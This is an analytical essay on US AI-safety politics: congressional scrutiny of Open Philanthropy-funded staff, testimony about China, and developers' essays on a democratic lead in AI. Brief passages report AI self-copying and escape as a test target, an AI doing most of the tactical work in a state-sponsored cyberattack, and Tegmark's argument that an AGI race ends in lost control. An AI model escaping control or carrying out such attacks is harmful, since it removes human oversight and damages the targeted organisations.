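The most careful criticism came from Congress. On 14 December 2023, three Republicans and three Democrats on the House Science Committee, led by its chairman, Frank Lucas, and its senior Democrat, Zoe Lofgren, wrote to the head of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). NIST, the Commerce Department agency that develops measurement methods and technical standards, was setting up a US AI Safety Institute to write guidance on AI risks and pay for outside research.

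The six members asked NIST for a briefing on how the institute would choose whom to fund. They had found "no notice of funding opportunity, announced competition, or public posting", and NIST had not discussed the awards when it briefed congressional staff three days earlier, according to *Lawmakers Push NIST for Transparency in AI Research Funding* (Riotta, 2023). They also asked NIST to hold safety researchers to the same scientific standards as other federal grant recipients.

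The Science Committee leaders had a low opinion of AI safety research. The Office of Rep. Valerie Foushee's *Science Committee Leaders Stress Importance of Diligence in NIST AI Safety Research* (2023) quotes their view that findings in the field are "often self-referential" and haven't benefited from criticism by outside experts. Researchers disagreed about the field's scope and definitions, and good tests for successive generations of language models might take years to develop. Nextgov's *House lawmakers press for transparency in NIST's new AI grant funding* reports that the members wanted NIST to avoid, among other things, invalid evaluation methods and research that companies would keep secret.

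The criticism was at least partly right, since in 2025 Harding and Kirk-Giannini still found no consensus on the field's boundaries. The complaint about self-reference is harder to assess because the committee named no weak studies in the passages it released.

Those passages do not mention China, effective altruism or any particular grant either. But VentureBeat's *NIST staffers revolt against potential appointment of effective altruist AI researcher* reported that the worry centred on a possible award to RAND. NIST did not immediately respond when Riotta's publication asked for comment.

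Ten weeks later, three of the members, including Lofgren, joined a request for another $10 million to establish the institute, according to the Office of Rep. Haley Stevens' *Stevens and Obernolte Request Additional $10 Million to Secure U.S. AI Leadership* (2024). The members were therefore not trying to block it. Their committee had also been hosting an Open Philanthropy-funded fellow when Politico's investigation came out, and this clearly didn't stop its leaders from criticising the field.

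In March 2024, VentureBeat reported that NIST staff had threatened to resign over the expected hiring of Paul Christiano, a former OpenAI researcher with ties to effective altruism, citing at least two anonymous sources. The staff feared that his beliefs would compromise the institute's objectivity. Divyansh Kaushik of the Federation of American Scientists replied that Biden's executive order required NIST to work on chemical, biological and nuclear risks from AI, and that Christiano was "extremely qualified" for that work.

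### Cruz's investigations

In July 2024 Cruz, the senior Republican on the Senate Commerce Committee, wrote to four federal agencies to ask which of their AI staff had come from outside organisations under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act. The act lets nonprofits pay people who work in government. One of the letters, published by the Senate Commerce Committee (2024), cites Politico's October 2023 investigation.

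Cruz guessed that outsiders must have done much of the agencies' work under Biden's order, because the agencies had completed more than 100 tasks after hiring only 150 AI specialists. The Senate Commerce Committee's *Sen. Cruz Opens Investigation into Big Tech Funding Salaries* also treats Moskovitz and the former Google chief Eric Schmidt as paying on behalf of technology companies, when both were private donors.

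His claim about the lack of records was better supported. Agencies didn't have to report these placements to the government's personnel office. Axios' *Ted Cruz probes tech money funding Biden AI staff* (2024) adds that the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, had warned in 2022 that the personnel office did not know how often agencies used the programme.

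Cruz's September letter to RAND was largely about censorship. He accused the Biden administration of using AI safety as a pretext to control speech and objected to RAND's studies of misinformation. Late in 2024 he asked the attorney general to investigate whether the Centre for the Governance of AI, a British nonprofit that studies AI risk, should have registered as a foreign agent. The centre had lobbied officials and spoken at a Senate forum. Cruz warned that importing European rules would "set the U.S. behind China", according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cruz Calls Out Potentially Illegal Foreign Influence on U.S. AI Policy* (2024).

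He also wrote that the centre seemed to focus on "left-wing social policy", because it listed unemployment and inequality among the risks of AI. Critics on the left had been complaining that safety advocates cared too little about such problems.

### Conflicts of interest

Nearly all the critics mentioned conflicts of interest, including Cruz and many of Politico's sources. Tim Stretton of the Project on Government Oversight, a watchdog group, also raised them in 2025, telling the Washington Examiner that the AI industry was "inserting its staffers into Congress". Open Philanthropy had granted OpenAI $30 million in 2017, and Moskovitz was a major investor in Anthropic's first funding round in 2021. A law that helped either company could benefit people close to the foundation that was paying for legislative staff.

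Open Philanthropy's spokesman, Mike Levine, replied that Horizon was a separate organisation and that the foundation "did not play an active role in screening, training, or placement of fellows". He said Horizon's founders had begun the programme as consultants to the foundation. His reply may be literally true, but it omits that the foundation listed its grant for the first class under the name "Open Philanthropy Technology Policy Fellowship" (Open Philanthropy, 2022) and had openly preferred applicants who shared its goals.

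Horizon said in its defence that hosts direct the fellows' work and that its fellows and donors "span the ideological spectrum". Stretton's description of fellows as the industry's staffers doesn't fit most of them, and nobody has shown that a fellow changed a bill to benefit a company. But the risk was real, most clearly in Blumenthal's office, where someone who had just come from OpenAI worked for a senator who wanted to license AI developers.

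Matheny's position was harder to defend. In September 2023, according to a company announcement that Cruz cites, he was one of five members of a trust that oversees Anthropic. He was also running RAND, which was about to help write an executive order covering companies like Anthropic, and he had millions of dollars from Open Philanthropy to spend there as he saw fit. This was a conflict of interest by any ordinary definition, even if his advice was entirely honest.

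### Distant risks and present harms

Politico and VentureBeat both reported the complaint that talk of extinction crowds out work on present harms. In VentureBeat, the complaint was about effective altruists, and the neglected subjects were bias, misinformation and ordinary cybersecurity. Kaushik answered that the government had asked for work on weapons risks. This shows that NIST's institute wasn't inventing its own priorities, but it doesn't show that the priorities were right.

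There is little evidence that concern about catastrophe crowded out anything else. Biden's order covered many areas of policy, and some of Horizon's fellows worked on present harms. RAND published a paper on AI-generated misinformation in April 2024, and Cruz criticised it for doing so. Congress has limited time, so some trade-off is likely, but the critics never identified a bill on present harms that failed because of safety advocates.

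### Rules that favour large companies

Deborah Raji, an AI researcher, argued that only a few companies could cope with a licensing system. The New American, a far-right magazine, quotes her saying that licensing "concentrates existing monopolies and entrenches them even further". Cruz, who disagrees with her on most other issues, similarly wrote that Biden's order would protect established AI companies.

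Levine told Politico that rules for the most powerful models would impose costs on rich companies like OpenAI and Anthropic and leave start-ups alone. Whether he is right depends on where lawmakers set the threshold. The threshold in Biden's order was too high to affect any small company. A licensing requirement for all work on "advanced AI" might have covered many more companies, but Congress never passed one.

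OpenAI's later behaviour also counts against the charge. *The AI Factions* (Gage, 2026) reports that by November 2026 its president, Greg Brockman, and his wife had given $25 million to Leading the Future, a network of political committees that opposes strict AI rules. According to Gage, the network believes that regulation entrenches incumbents and helps China. If rules protected companies like OpenAI, Brockman would be spending a lot of money against his own company's interests. The charge is more reasonable against Anthropic, which has supported several rules that safety advocates want.

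### Hostility to China

Only a few critics, chiefly Jacobin in its article on CSET, complained that safety advocates were worsening relations with China. Few people connected the advocates with China policy at all. Lazzaro's newsletter of 17 October 2023, for example, opened with the Open Philanthropy network and then reported, as a separate item, that the United States was about to tighten its limits on chip sales to China. RAND, one of the network's main beneficiaries, had contributed research to those limits.

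Most critics were looking for people who wanted to regulate American companies, and restrictions on China were popular in both parties. A journalist who regards chip controls as ordinary national security policy has no reason to investigate who proposed them.

People in the network have since been fairly open about their role. In a post on the Effective Altruism Forum (*lukeprog's quick takes*), Luke Muehlhauser, who led Open Philanthropy's grantmaking on AI governance, listed the controls on chips and chipmaking equipment among examples of "arguably" concrete progress on the worst AI risks. He credited the progress to dozens of people working mostly behind the scenes.

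In April 2026 the Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* connected the funding to the chip controls, but its complaint was that the controls served Anthropic. Ben Buchanan, one of the officials behind the controls, told the newspaper that he had followed all the ethics rules and "answered only to President Biden and the senior White House staff". He added that he had spent his whole career trying to ensure that the United States, not China, led the world in AI. Safety advocates clearly helped to restrict China's access to chips, though whether that was hostile or prudent is a separate argument.

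### What changed afterwards

The hiring and the grants continued despite the criticism. The Commerce Department appointed Christiano in April 2024, and its announcement, *U.S. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo announces expansion*, listed his technical work at OpenAI among his qualifications. Open Philanthropy made another grant to RAND, recorded in *RAND Corporation Emerging Technology Fellowships and Research 2024* (2024), for the training programme and research fund it had supported before Politico's investigation.

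Disclosure does not seem to have improved much either. The Washington Examiner had to use the Freedom of Information Act to learn how Matheny had brought Buchanan into the White House. The documents show that Georgetown University kept paying Buchanan's salary and that the government reimbursed the university every month. In a Horizon fellowship, by contrast, the nonprofit bears the cost.

In 2025 Moskovitz answered one criticism by transferring his stake in Anthropic, reportedly worth about $500 million by then, to his charity to avoid the appearance of a conflict of interest.

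Safety groups were talking about national security before Politico's investigation, which suggests they did not start doing so to escape the criticism. Jeff Alstott presented RAND's proposals for AI rules at a Senate hearing on threats to national security on 19 September 2023, more than three weeks before the investigation appeared. CSET had been writing about AI and security since 2019.

In November 2024, Muehlhauser said he expected Open Philanthropy's grantees to work more with Republicans, but he gave the election as the reason. He also said that Good Ventures, which funds most of the grants, did not consider itself the right funder for some kinds of right-of-centre AI advocacy. His team sent those proposals to other donors.

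Lawmakers had their own reasons to describe safety work as competition. In January 2024 four senators, three of whom had fellows in their offices, asked for $10 million for the AI Safety Institute so that America could lead in setting standards, according to Nextgov's *Lawmakers request extra $10M for NIST AI research* (2024). In May 2025 the leaders of the House China Committee suggested that the institute assess the abilities and weaknesses of Chinese models and help companies prevent theft. Both requests gave Washington a reason to keep the institute unrelated to human extinction.

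### "Effective altruism" as a term of abuse

The label "effective altruist" resurfaced under Trump. In February 2026, Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. Anthropic said in its *Statement on the comments from Secretary of War Pete Hegseth* (2026) that these were the only two exceptions it had requested. Hegseth announced that he would designate the company a supply chain risk. In a post reproduced on the Effective Altruism Forum as *Department of War*, he accused it of hiding behind "the sanctimonious rhetoric of 'effective altruism'". Scribner (2026) reports in *This obscure philosophy has become Trump's new AI bogeyman* that neither Dario Amodei nor his sister Daniela, Anthropic's president, has identified as an effective altruist.

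The attacks became a campaign in September 2026, after Amodei and other industry leaders called for slower development. The Pentagon posted the slogan "Americanism, not effective altruism". David Sacks, a former White House AI lead who still advised Trump, blamed a "Doomer Industrial Complex" for regulation that could make America less competitive. Scribner summarises the administration's case as a warning that the safety advocates' worldview could put the country behind China. *Trump allies open new front on Anthropic CEO* (Curi and Caputo, 2026) reported that Trump's allies also set out to make Amodei the face of "doomerism". At the time, Amodei was asking Washington for stricter chip controls on China.

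The campaign may not have worked. In *How 'Effective Altruism' went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain*, Nolan and Forlini (2026) note that hostility to AI seemed to grow after the campaign began, and cite a Politico poll in which 63% of Americans saw at least a moderate risk that AI would destroy humanity. Few of those people can have got the idea from effective altruists.

In conservative publications, Crozier (2026) repeated the funding charge in *Anthropic allies are behind 'independent' groups ringing AI alarm bells*, and Wang (2026), in *How Effective Altruists Coordinated the AI Slowdown Narrative*, alleged a "premeditated effort" to win support for a government-mandated slowdown. On the left, Gyauch-Lewis (2026), in *The Sudden Return of Effective Altruism*, described the movement as a justification for oligarchy that suited Silicon Valley's rich.

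People who want to stop the AI companies have also taken up the conflict-of-interest charge. In *Effective Altruism is Too Tied to the AI Industry to Stop It*, Williams (2026) argues that the effective altruism movement has grown too close to the companies and too willing to hand the future to AI. Critics in 2023 feared that Open Philanthropy's ties to OpenAI and Anthropic would produce rules that suited those companies, whereas Williams fears that such ties will prevent the movement from stopping them.

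## What safety witnesses told Congress about China, 2023–2025

In the first big congressional hearings after ChatGPT appeared, witnesses who wanted strict AI rules seldom discussed China unless members of Congress brought it up. By December 2025, an Anthropic executive was giving a Senate subcommittee 13 pages of testimony, almost all of it about China. Some of the difference comes from who invited the witnesses, since a panel on East Asia has different interests from a panel on AI oversight.

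Witnesses choose what to put in their opening statements, but their answers depend on what members ask. An opening statement that describes a race with China is therefore better evidence that the witness favors that framing than agreement with a senator during questioning.

### Altman and Marcus in May 2023

On 16 May 2023 a Senate Judiciary subcommittee heard from OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman, an IBM executive, and Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and well-known critic of language models. Altman and Marcus both asked for much stricter rules, and Marcus had signed the Future of Life Institute's letter calling for a six-month pause. Still, neither is a typical safety advocate. Altman was selling the technology he warned about, and Marcus guessed that AGI might be 50 years away and talked mostly about misinformation.

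Neither man mentioned China in his opening statement, according to the transcript, the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I* (2024). Altman came closest when he said that powerful AI should reflect democratic values and that "U.S. leadership is critical". He asked for licences and tests for models above a certain capability level. When Senator John Kennedy later pressed the witnesses for specific reforms, Altman named three: an agency that could grant and revoke licences, safety tests (for example, of whether a model can copy itself and escape), and independent audits.

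Senator Lindsey Graham got Altman to agree that China was doing AI research, then argued that no international arrangement would work without dealing with China. Altman replied that a world organisation might not be necessary, as long as some set of standards had global effect. He had already told Senator Dick Durbin that the International Atomic Energy Agency was a precedent for this, and that America's power over the chip supply chain might let it set standards that other countries would have to join.

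The Biden administration had used the same power seven months earlier to cut China off from advanced chips. Altman described a different use, in which access to chips would give other countries a reason to accept common rules. He didn't explain what would persuade China to accept those rules after it had lost access.

Altman named China himself only once, when Senator Peter Welch asked what could go wrong with a new AI agency. He said one danger was slowing American industry so much that "China or somebody else makes faster progress". Another was burdening small companies, so he suggested putting the pressure on OpenAI, Google and the few others in the lead. That would protect start-ups, but it wouldn't address the danger of falling behind China, because the leading companies are the ones Chinese developers are trying to catch. Altman still wanted the agency, and he treated competition with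 China as a reason to design its rules carefully.

Marcus said he fully agreed with Altman's list of dangers and added the risk that big companies might capture the regulator. He wanted an international body modelled on CERN, the European physics laboratory, but devoted to AI safety. He said it had to involve "the whole world and not just the U.S.", which implies a place for China, though he never named the country. He admitted that the diplomacy was beyond him, but argued that companies should support the idea because they would not want to train a different model for each of 190 jurisdictions.

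Richard Blumenthal, the subcommittee's chairman, otherwise favoured regulation, but he made the bluntest argument that foreign competition counted against caution. After Senator Josh Hawley asked the witnesses about the six-month pause, Blumenthal warned that "we have adversaries that are moving ahead" and compared a complete stop to sticking one's head in the sand. Marcus conceded that he didn't think a pause was realistic and said he had signed the letter to draw attention to the problem. He said America surely needed research "to keep pace with our foreign rivals", but that releasing a product to 100 million people was another matter. He said a company could find the problems sooner by releasing it to a million or ten million people first.

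This distinction helps anyone who wants both safety and a lead over China, since limits on releases needn't slow research. Such limits work well against the harms Marcus had in mind, such as bad medical advice and political manipulation. They help much less with a system that becomes dangerous during training or inside the company that built it, the cases that worry many safety advocates most.

Altman also opposed the six-month pause, but not because of China. He said OpenAI was not training GPT-5 and had no plans to do so in the next six months. He preferred requiring models to pass tests over imposing a "calendar-clock pause", partly because nobody had said what should happen after the six months.

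### Matheny and Murdick in June 2023

Five weeks later the House Science Committee held a hearing on AI and the national interest. The five witnesses included Jason Matheny of RAND and Dewey Murdick, the executive director of CSET. The committee's chairman, Frank Lucas, talked about China before any of them spoke, according to the committee's transcript, *Artificial Intelligence* (2024). He cited a ranking of universities by number of AI papers published, in which nine of the top ten were Chinese and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology came tenth. "Our adversaries are catching up," he said, though he also said that progress did not have to come at the expense of safety.

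In his opening statement, Matheny used the same concern about American leadership to argue for regulation, but did not mention China. The United States led the world in AI, he said, but a major accident or misuse "could dissolve our lead", much as nuclear accidents had set back nuclear power. He said government standards had helped the early American aviation and drug industries by making their products safer and earning consumers' trust, and could do the same for AI.

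This argument works well for products that people can choose not to buy, but less well for a military system or a model that a company uses only for its own research, because neither depends much on public trust. A government that thinks it is in a race for military supremacy might accept a few accidents.

Matheny's proposals were more specific than anything in the May hearing. He wanted:

- research on controls built into AI chips, which would stop anyone from developing large models without safeguards
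- risk assessments before developers train very large models, and safety tests before they release them
- reports to the government on very large computing clusters and training runs, such as those involving more than 10²⁶ operations
- a requirement in federal contracts that cloud companies check who their customers are before letting them train large models
- security rules to prevent the theft of models.

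President Biden's executive order used the same threshold four months later. This fits the reports that RAND helped draft the order, though it doesn't prove that Matheny came up with the number. His testimony also shows that at least some of RAND's advice was public well before the press took an interest in it.

Several of the proposals would also have restricted China. Cloud companies that screen their customers might find terrorists or Chinese military laboratories, and rules against theft would protect models from both. Matheny presented the reporting and screening rules as ways to prevent accidental or intentional misuse, but a representative who cared only about China could have voted for them without accepting his arguments about safety.

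Murdick discussed China in his opening statement, mainly to calm people down. He called it a "peer innovator" that was never far ahead or far behind, and added that the Chinese were "not 10 feet tall". He concluded, "We should not let the fear of China surpassing us deter our oversight". His reason was that Beijing had different priorities. It wanted AI for military decisions and mass surveillance, and it was wary of chatbots because it couldn't fully control them. When Lucas asked him to expand, Murdick said a language model might bring up Tiananmen Square or compare China's president to Winnie the Pooh. China was already writing rules that constrained its own developers.

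Murdick's view that deploying large language models was not a priority for China's leaders is out of date, since Beijing's AI+ Initiative has promoted AI throughout the economy. His description of China as never far behind has proved much more accurate, though it makes it harder to persuade Congress to follow his advice about oversight.

Murdick did not oppose holding China back. Representative Haley Stevens, who also sat on the House committee on competition with the Chinese Communist Party, told the witnesses "we're in a race right now" and warned that without guardrails to support the technology, "our lunch will be eaten". She asked Murdick who could bring countries together on responsible AI. He answered that the United States and its allies were stronger than China on most measures and that export controls would work only if these countries acted together. CSET's 2020 papers had combined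 the same two views.

Witnesses at this hearing used the goal of American leadership in AI to argue for different policies, so a witness's support for that goal told Congress very little about which policies he or she wanted. Matheny cited American leadership to argue for safety standards, a venture capitalist for public computing power, and the head of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, for open-source development. Rumman Chowdhury, who had worked on AI ethics at Twitter, said it was "simply untrue" that America would fall behind unless it invested in AI at all costs. She argued that the real advantage was trustworthiness, and that "brakes help you drive faster".

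### Amodei, Russell, Bengio and Toner

The panel at the Judiciary subcommittee's hearing of 25 July 2023 was much closer to the core of the safety movement. Digital Watch's *US Senate Hearing on Oversight of AI* (2023) lists the witnesses as Dario Amodei; Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern neural networks; and Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist. Russell told the senators that he had spent a decade on how to keep control over machines that will eventually be more powerful than people (Russell 2023, *Stuart Russell Testifies on AI Regulation at U.S. Senate Hearing*). That problem is largely the same whichever country builds the machines.

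Amodei first recommended that the United States secure the supply chain, from chipmaking equipment to the models on companies' servers, to keep its lead and keep the technology from bad actors. He then asked for a system of testing and auditing for new models, and for money to improve the science of measuring them. Anthropic therefore asked for limits on chips and supervision of its own industry in the same statement, more than two years before its testimony on China.

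When Blumenthal asked about foreign competitors, Russell said that Americans had slightly overstated the threat from China. He said Chinese developers had mostly built inferior imitations of American systems, though the Chinese government did want to lead. Bengio asked for international coordination alongside national rules.

Helen Toner of CSET testified before the same subcommittee in September 2024, less than a year after she left OpenAI's board in the dispute over Altman's dismissal. She asked for disclosure requirements, outside audits and protection for whistleblowers. *The Illusion of China's AI Prowess*, her 2023 Foreign Affairs essay with Jenny Xiao and Jeffrey Ding, had argued that regulation would not cause America to lose its lead, a conclusion much like Murdick's.

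### Anthropic's testimony in 2025

In June 2025 Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, testified to the House's China committee. He wanted stronger chip controls and government testing of AI models, and he expected extremely powerful systems within about two years. Mark Beall, a former Pentagon official representing the advocacy group AI Policy Network, appeared beside him and warned of a danger from the technology itself, superintelligence that nobody could control.

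Those dangers were much less prominent in the statement that Tarun Chhabra, by then Anthropic's head of national security, submitted to the Senate Foreign Relations subcommittee on East Asia on 2 December. In *Countering China’s Challenge to American AI Leadership*, Chhabra (2025) called chips and the tools to make them "the single most significant, controllable factor" that could let China close the gap. Chhabra, who had been a key architect of the October 2022 controls, told senators that the Biden administration's action had not been "decisive or rapid enough".

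Chhabra divided the competition into three parts: building the most capable models, spreading American AI around the world, and using AI in the economy and the armed forces. He credited China with several strengths. It had added more than 400 gigawatts of electricity generating capacity in 2024, over ten times as much as the United States. It produced far more science and engineering graduates, and its shipbuilding capacity was more than 200 times America's.

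According to Chhabra, computing power was the only thing frontier developers need in which China lagged seriously. He estimated that the best American-designed chips were about four times as capable as the best Chinese ones, and that companies probably made a hundred times as many. If he is right, chips are the obvious place to apply pressure. But his own list of Chinese strengths suggests that a lead in models might not bring victory in the other two parts of the competition, because a country with plenty of power stations and factories can do a lot with the second-best model.

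Three of his four requests were for tighter restrictions. He asked Washington to keep blocking sales of Blackwell chips and the slightly older H200s to China, and said relaxing the controls could look as foolish in hindsight as admitting China to the World Trade Organization. (Trump approved H200 sales the same month.) He wanted U.S. allies to match American limits on chipmaking equipment, including parts and servicing. He also wanted Congress and the administration to consider restricting Chinese companies' access to frontier models and closing the gaps that let them rent computing power abroad.

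Chhabra raised safety mainly in his fourth request, for a "trusted AI" framework with allied countries. He listed censorship, political bias and misaligned behaviour, meaning behaviour that departs from what a system's designers intended, among the risks of Chinese models. He pointed out that leading Chinese laboratories do not usually publish tests for misaligned behaviour. Under his framework, developers would test their models before release and publish the results, which he expected would lead allies to prefer American models.

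Matheny had also presented safety as a competitive advantage, but he wanted the American government to impose duties on American developers. Chhabra favored voluntary standards, with Chinese models comparing badly, and proposed no compulsory safety tests for companies like Anthropic. He wanted "as large of a lead as possible", the phrase Jake Sullivan had used in 2022, for the sake of national security and democratic values. He did not argue that a bigger lead would give American developers time to be careful, which is the main safety case for chip controls.

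Anthropic was supporting transparency laws elsewhere, so it would be unfair to conclude that it had stopped caring about domestic rules. But a senator who knew the company only from this statement would have thought of AI safety largely as a problem with Chinese products.

Chhabra's most vivid evidence involved an American product. In September 2025, Anthropic found that a Chinese state-sponsored group was using its Claude Code tool to attack about 30 organisations. The AI did 80 to 90% of the tactical work, and people stepped in only for the important decisions. This supports his request to restrict access to models far better than it supports chip controls, since the attackers needed no advanced chips of their own. It is also a good reason to have outsiders test American models for misuse, although he concluded instead that defenders need better AI.

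The requested restriction on access would also have helped Anthropic commercially, because a law that applied to every developer would have stopped rivals from picking up the customers Anthropic had turned away. The company had recently barred customers anywhere in the world that were majority-owned by Chinese firms, and Chhabra said it was the only frontier developer to do so. He described this as putting national security ahead of near-term profit, which seems fair.

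### Employer, committee and date

Five of the witnesses show how widely the testimony varied.

| Witness | Where China came up | View of China | Main requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altman, May 2023 | Under questioning | Could gain if rules slow American companies | Licences, safety tests, outside audits |
| Marcus, May 2023 | Only as unnamed "foreign rivals", under questioning | America must keep up in research | Safety review before mass release, a monitoring agency, an international body |
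| Matheny, June 2023 | Not in his opening statement | None given there; an accident could cost America its lead | Reports on large training runs, customer checks, tests, chip-based controls |
| Murdick, June 2023 | In his opening statement and under questioning | A close rival whose strength Americans exaggerate | AI education, incident reports, outside audits |
| Chhabra, December 2025 | Throughout his prepared statement | Seeks dominance, but is short of chips | Tighter controls on chips, tools and access; voluntary safety standards |

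The meaning of "lead" also changed. In May 2023 it often meant being first to write the rules. Altman told Durbin that the United States "should lead here and do things first" before seeking something global, and Marcus hoped the country would take the lead in an international agency. Blumenthal complained that Europe was ahead on regulation. For Chhabra, leading meant having better models and more chips, and getting other countries to use them.

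Throughout the period, witnesses said little about China as a partner in reducing shared risks. Marcus's proposal for a neutral research body and Altman's comparison with the International Atomic Energy Agency both allowed for such a partnership, but neither man proposed talks with Beijing. Chhabra's framework was for allies and like-minded countries.

The committee probably explains most of the difference in how much witnesses talked about China. Chhabra, for example, testified at a hearing whose title was about China's challenge, so he had little room to discuss licensing companies like OpenAI. Witnesses' employers seem to matter more for what they concluded. Murdick and Toner, both from CSET, thought that fear of China was a poor reason to avoid regulation, while all three Anthropic witnesses wanted to protect America's advantage in chips. In 2023 Anthropic made a supply-chain recommendation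 alongside domestic testing, and by 2025 its statement was almost entirely about China. But its witnesses appeared before different committees, so its emphasis may have shifted less than this suggests.

The political climate had also changed. In 2023 Graham was urging Altman to accept a licensing agency. By 2025 DeepSeek had made Chinese competition much more visible, and the White House was hostile to regulation. Altman told the Senate Commerce Committee in May 2025 that requiring government approval before companies release their models would be disastrous. The committee's chairman, Ted Cruz, wanted fewer rules, so even Altman's reversal could reflect the change in audience as well as the later date.

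The testimony of a few prominent witnesses isn't enough to establish how common any of these arguments was. Committees choose whom to invite, often because they already know what the person will say, so a safety advocate with an unwelcome view of China may never be invited. A proper comparison would cover every AI hearing in the period, separate prepared statements from answers to questions, and include witnesses with no connection to AI safety. If those witnesses also talked more about China by 2025, the change in Anthropic's testimony would be weak evidence about safety advocates in particular.

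## Essays by AI developers calling for a democratic lead

In July 2024 Sam Altman of OpenAI wrote a newspaper article arguing that democracies must stay ahead of authoritarian states in AI. Dario Amodei of Anthropic made the same case in a series of essays that ran until November 2026. Amodei consistently supported denying China advanced chips, but in 2024 he wanted democracies to scale up AI quickly, and by September 2026 he wanted them to slow it down.

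### Altman's two futures

On 25 July 2024 The Washington Post published Altman's article, *Who will control the future of AI?* Ma's *Sam Altman issues call to arms to ensure ‘democratic AI’* (2024) quotes him calling this the "urgent question of our time". He saw only two answers. Either the United States and its allies would lead and spread the benefits of AI widely, or authoritarian governments would use it to strengthen and extend their power. GZERO Media's *What Sam Altman wants from Washington* identifies the authoritarian side as China and Russia.

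Altman had four requests. He wanted better security to stop rivals from stealing models and data. He wanted companies to build far more data centres and power stations in partnership with the government. He also wanted clear rules on exports and foreign investment in AI, and new international arrangements for setting norms, for which he suggested the International Atomic Energy Agency as one possible model. Axios' *Altman urges U.S. action to beat China in AI race* (2024) quotes his complaint that Washington was not showing "the level of seriousness that this warrants".

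These requests suited OpenAI, which needed enormous amounts of electricity and computing power. They did not include the licensing agency that Altman had proposed to the Senate 14 months earlier. GZERO Media read the article as hinting that Washington should trust the industry to regulate itself. Jason Green-Lowe, who ran an advocacy group that wanted Congress to require safe AI, agreed with Altman about cybersecurity and export controls. But he thought the article did not address the full problem, according to the Center for AI Policy's *CAIP Responds to Altman's AI Governance Op-Ed* (2024).

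### The entente strategy

Amodei published *Machines of Loving Grace* in October 2024. Most of this long essay describes what powerful AI could do for medicine, mental health and poor countries. In a section on peace and government, he argues that AI will not favour democracy automatically, because it could also give authoritarian governments better propaganda, surveillance and weapons. His best guess at a response was an "entente strategy", a name he took from a RAND paper that had not yet appeared. It has four parts:

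1. A coalition of democracies secures its supply chain, scales up AI quickly, and blocks or delays its adversaries' access to chips and chipmaking equipment.
2. The coalition uses its advantage in AI to gain clear military superiority.
3. It offers a share of AI's benefits to more and more countries in return for their support. Amodei compares this to Atoms for Peace, the American programme of the 1950s that shared civilian nuclear technology.
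4. Its worst adversaries become so isolated that they do better by giving up the competition and accepting the same offer.

Amodei hoped the result might be an "eternal 1991", a lasting version of the dominance democracies had when the Soviet Union collapsed. He thought even a temporary advantage might be enough if the coalition could make it last.

In this strategy, a lead over China gives democracies power, and Amodei did not suggest using any of that lead to work on safety. Scaling quickly could even leave developers too little time for testing. The strategy also depends on China accepting a permanently inferior position, which it would have strong reason to resist while it still could.

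### Tegmark's reply

Max Tegmark, a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and president of the Future of Life Institute, replied within days in *The Hopium Wars: the AGI Entente Delusion*. His argument runs as follows:

1. In an ordinary arms race, the winner ends up better off than the loser.
2. The winner of a race to AGI would benefit only if it could control what it had built.
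3. Developers are closer to building AGI than to knowing how to control it. Amodei himself thought that powerful AI might arrive as early as 2026.
4. Whichever side finishes first will therefore probably lose control, and both sides will suffer the consequences. Tegmark calls this a "suicide race".
5. People can have most of the benefits that Amodei describes without AGI, by building "tool AI", meaning systems that help with particular goals and stay under human control.
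6. Each government therefore has a selfish reason to stop its own companies from building AGI. The United States and China could each impose binding safety standards at home, then press other countries to join a moratorium.

Even a hawk who wanted America to dominate China could accept the whole argument without trusting Beijing, because an uncontrollable machine would not make America dominant.

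Tegmark's argument depends nearly entirely on his claim about control. If a government thinks it has a good chance of controlling AGI, it will see a benefit in building it first and expect a ban on its own companies to help its rival. Tegmark's alternative also needs a workable line between tools and AGI, which is hard to draw because companies make much of their money from agents that work for long periods with little supervision. But he identified a real gap in the entente strategy, which relies on extremely powerful AI to secure military superiority and doesn't explain how the coalition would keep that AI under control.

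### The Trump administration and DeepSeek

In January 2025 Amodei made his case to the incoming Trump administration in an essay with Matt Pottinger, who had been deputy national security adviser in Trump's first term. In *Trump Can Keep America's AI Advantage*, Amodei and Pottinger (2025) predicted that by 2027 AI would probably be smarter than Nobel Prize winners in most fields of science and engineering, and asked readers to imagine "a country of geniuses contained in a data center". They wrote that the new administration had a chance to establish a historic advantage for America and the free world, and that it would need both strong export controls and an active effort to develop AI.

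Later that month DeepSeek released R1, a model that came close to the best American ones in some respects, apparently for far less money. Many commentators concluded that chip controls had failed. Amodei argued the opposite in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*.

He estimated that the cost of training a model to a given level of ability was falling about fourfold each year. DeepSeek trained V3, the base for R1, roughly a year after American companies developed the models people compared it with. He estimated that it was also about a factor of two behind them in training. An eightfold saving (four times two) would therefore have been normal, and he saw no sign of a breakthrough that made chips less important. He also did not expect cheaper training to reduce the demand for chips, because better models are so valuable that companies spend whatever they save on training even stronger ones.

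Amodei expected that AI smarter than almost all humans at almost everything would most likely arrive in 2026 or 2027, and that building it would take millions of chips and at least tens of billions of dollars. If China could get that many chips, both America and China would have such AI, and he feared that China would put more of its talent and money into military uses. If China could not get them, only America and its allies would have such AI, at least for a time. They might then keep their lead for good, because AI could help build better AI.

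Espionage could ruin this plan, but export controls would still limit how many copies of a stolen model China could run, and so how much work China could get from it.

In this essay, as in *Machines of Loving Grace*, the lead was meant to determine which countries would be powerful. The idea that a lead could make AI safer became prominent in Amodei's essays only in 2026.

### A lead of 12 to 24 months

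In *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), Amodei compared the arrival of powerful AI to a dangerous rite of passage for humanity. According to Puel (2026), in *Dario Amodei appelle à ralentir le développement de l’IA (texte intégral)*, Amodei saw AI as an existential risk in January 2026 but believed that slowing it down was fundamentally impossible, because autocracies would carry on if democracies held back.

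Amodei allowed a modest exception, arguing that if Washington denied autocracies chips and chipmaking equipment for a few years, democracies would gain time to build AI more carefully and still finish first. This is the main safety argument for chip controls, and his call for an entente did not include it.

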